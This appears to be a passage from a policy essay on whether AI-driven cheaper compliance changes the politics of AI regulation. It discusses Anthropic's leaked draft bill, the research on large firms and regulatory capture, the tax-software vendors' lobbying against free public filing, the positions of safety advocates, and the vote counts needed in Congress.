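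Gold (2026) reports in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that safety advocates were furious and that the leak put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied with this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it will accept. Anthropic has said it will revise part of the text.

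A company that drafts a weak law for itself is doing something close to regulatory capture in Stigler's sense, but the main losers would be the people the law was meant to protect, not start-ups. Sacks's charge is therefore partly true, though not for the reason he gives.

### Do large firms lobby for costs that hurt their rivals?

In *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023), the economist Shikhar Singla used machine learning to extract compliance costs from American regulatory documents covering 1970 to 2018. When these costs rose, sales, employment and profits fell on average at small firms and rose at large ones. Singla attributes 31 to 37% of the growth in market power over the period to regulation. Large firms opposed regulation in general but pushed for the rules that hurt small firms.

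Singla's result supports the small-firm objection more strongly than Trebbi and colleagues' finding that mid-sized firms spend the largest share of their wages on compliance. But Singla takes costs from official documents, while Trebbi and colleagues estimate them from employees' tasks, and official cost estimates can be badly wrong, so neither study settles the matter. Singla's result also describes the economy as a whole and can't show what one AI company wants.

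It does, though, suggest looking for a large firm that opposes most of a bill but supports the one duty its smaller rivals cannot meet. Anthropic's framework doesn't fit that pattern, because its most expensive duties, including the outside evaluations, apply only to very large developers.

Campaign money doesn't split neatly between large labs and start-ups either. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z, the leading advocate for start-ups. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, which exempts nearly every start-up. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

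Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November midterms and the pro-safety groups did well. But Democrats won widely for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence about how AI campaign spending affects elections.

People who favour regulation also suspect the labs. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down, and questions whether the industry should police itself. Karpf concludes that Amodei should have less power, while Sacks concludes that Congress should reject Amodei's rules. We therefore can't infer from suspicion of a large company whether a rule is too strict or too weak.

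### Large firms that use AI

Banks, manufacturers and retailers use AI without building frontier models, and in Europe they have been among the main opponents of strict rules. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Philips, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping requirements. Lawmakers later approved a shorter delay.

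These companies could save more from automation than anybody else. In the example with variable costs, the large firm saved about $15 million a year. A company in that position may well soften its opposition to rules that mostly require records, tests and reports.

Even if compliance became cheaper, a large firm would probably still object to fines based on its worldwide turnover and to standards that nobody has written yet. It can make both objections without mentioning start-ups. If it does mention them, one can ask whether it would support the rule if small firms were exempt and its own duties stayed the same.

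### Compliance vendors and the record of tax software

Vendors tell customers that compliance is easy with the right product. Delve, for example, allegedly promised compliance for ten hours of work. This helps the optimists' case, but a vendor's income depends on compliance remaining difficult for anyone who doesn't buy the product. If lawmakers simplified the rule and halved the work of complying, the most the small firm in the worked example would pay for its tool would fall from $300,000 to $150,000 a year. A free public tool could bring that amount close to zero.

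American tax-preparation software shows how a vendor may respond to that threat. In 2005 California began testing ReadyReturn, which sent some taxpayers returns the state had already filled in. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, lobbied against it, and in 2006 spent about $1 million supporting an unsuccessful candidate for state controller who opposed the service.

Intuit and its competitors did better in Washington. In 2002 the Internal Revenue Service promised not to offer its own free online filing service, and in return a group of software companies promised to let lower-income taxpayers file free. In 2019 the news organization ProPublica reported that Intuit had hidden its free version from search engines. A 2020 audit by the Treasury's inspector general found that only 2.4% of eligible taxpayers had used the free programme, while more than 14 million may have paid for software they could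 have used free.

The IRS dropped its promise at the end of 2019 and opened its own free service, Direct File, in 12 states in 2024. Nearly 300,000 people used it in 2025, when it covered 25 states. The Trump administration closed it before the 2026 filing season. Intuit had argued for years that such a service was unnecessary, but lobbying may not have caused the closure, since officials cited low use and many Republicans opposed the service anyway.

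Vendors of AI compliance tools could have as much to protect. If 5,000 small firms each paid $20,000 a year, vendors would collect $100 million a year, and at $280,000 each they would collect $1.4 billion. The public tool in the earlier example would cost $30 million over five years. A lawmaker who proposes a public tool should expect vendors to call it wasteful, and should not promise to keep the government out of the market in exchange for free versions that vendors control.

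### Safety advocates

Safety advocates want more than the labs have offered, and they don't object to the cost of strict rules, so cheaper compliance can't win them over. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but wants to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible" and seek an international agreement. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and data protection.

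Cheaper compliance could change which firms advocates of strict rules want to regulate. Under Bradford's formula, if AI cuts the fixed cost of compliance by 90%, the smallest size of firm worth covering also falls by 90%. For example, if lawmakers had used the formula to set the $500 million revenue threshold, which they didn't, they should now lower it to $50 million. An advocate who accepted the exemption for smaller firms as a political compromise could fairly ask to reopen it.

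This would give small developers a stake in the debate again. A firm with $60 million in revenue that spends nothing on the rule today would start paying to comply because compliance had become cheap.

O'Keefe and Frazier hope the two sides can strike a deal. Supporters of regulation would agree to wait, and opponents would commit now to rules that start once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier explain that the commitment matters because supporters have little reason to trust a vague promise to regulate later. The deal could attract opponents whose real worry is cost. It offers little to Lifland, who wants to act before AI becomes that capable, or to a16z, which objects to regulating development however little compliance costs.

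### Legislators

The Republicans who blocked federal rules in 2026 relied mostly on other arguments. In interviews that September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe, and warned about competition from China (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills from moving quickly that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

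Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. LawAI reports that Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with striking cyber abilities. Trahan joined because of a danger, so lower compliance costs would not have been needed to persuade her.

The election then changed who has to be persuaded. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But President Trump can veto bills. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) cites the veto as a reason to expect only light regulation.

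Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If every member voted and all Democrats were in favour, supporters would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. If there were no veto to override, they would need four Republican senators to end debate.

The small-firm objection could make a difference among those few dozen members. Sympathy for small banks helped win votes from both parties for the 2018 relief law, and a member who cares about local businesses may want to see what a rule costs a ten-person firm. Lawmakers from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety legislation in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). Its Republican members are a sensible place to start.

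The labs may not be the best advocates for the claim that compliance is affordable. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and the White House increasingly see AI leaders as a political liability. A lawmaker who suspects regulatory capture would learn more from a small firm's compliance invoices than from Anthropic's or OpenAI's promise that the rule is affordable.

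### When cheap compliance invites more rules

The calculations so far assume that the rule stays the same while the cost of meeting it falls. But lawmakers may decide that firms can now do more, and tighten the rule. The Hamburg court reasoned similarly about terms of service, which language models can now read.

Ohm warns that if software on one side writes the reports and software on the other reads them, nobody has much reason to keep the law simple. He fears laws that are "more complex and technocratic and beyond human comprehension", with new openings for fraud and unfair competition. He wants lawmakers to keep rules on a human scale even when machines can handle more.

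The economists Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan made a similar argument about taxes in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government* (2003). A tax does harm beyond the money it raises, for example by discouraging work, and taxpayers resist it partly for that reason. If the government finds a less harmful way to collect the same money, taxpayers resist less and the government grows. In their comparison of countries, those with broader, flatter taxes tended to have larger governments.

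Something similar happened to Milton Friedman, who during the Second World War helped design the American system of withholding income tax from wages. Friedman, an opponent of big government, later wished there were a way to abolish withholding.

Suppose the cheap tool has cut the small firm's cost to $120,000 a year. If lawmakers ask for 3.3 times as much work, and the price of the tool rises in proportion, the firm is back to spending $400,000 a year. (If the tool's price stays at $20,000, reaching $400,000 takes 3.8 times as much work.) The public may still gain, because the same money now pays for much more testing. But the extra work may also just produce more reports that nobody uses.

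The firm that can't use the tool would be much worse off, because doing the larger job by hand would cost it $1.33 million a year, or 27% of its revenue. A monopoly vendor would gain, because a tool that does three quarters of the larger job is worth up to $1 million a year to its customer instead of $300,000. So more demanding rules could bring back the small-firm objection and make it stronger, unless good tools are available to everybody.

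American law might not stop agencies from adding requirements as compliance gets easier, because some of its limits depend on how much burden a rule imposes. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, federal agencies have to estimate how many hours a new form will take and get approval from the White House budget office. Under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, an agency can skip its analysis of small firms if it certifies that a rule will not affect many of them significantly. If AI cuts a report from 120 hours to 12, both checks become easier to pass, and an agency could require ten such reports for the same total hours.

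Agencies could publish two estimates of the compliance burden of every new duty, one for a firm with a compliance tool and one for a firm without. Reviewers under the Paperwork Reduction Act could then ask why the agency needs each report, even if it takes few hours to produce.
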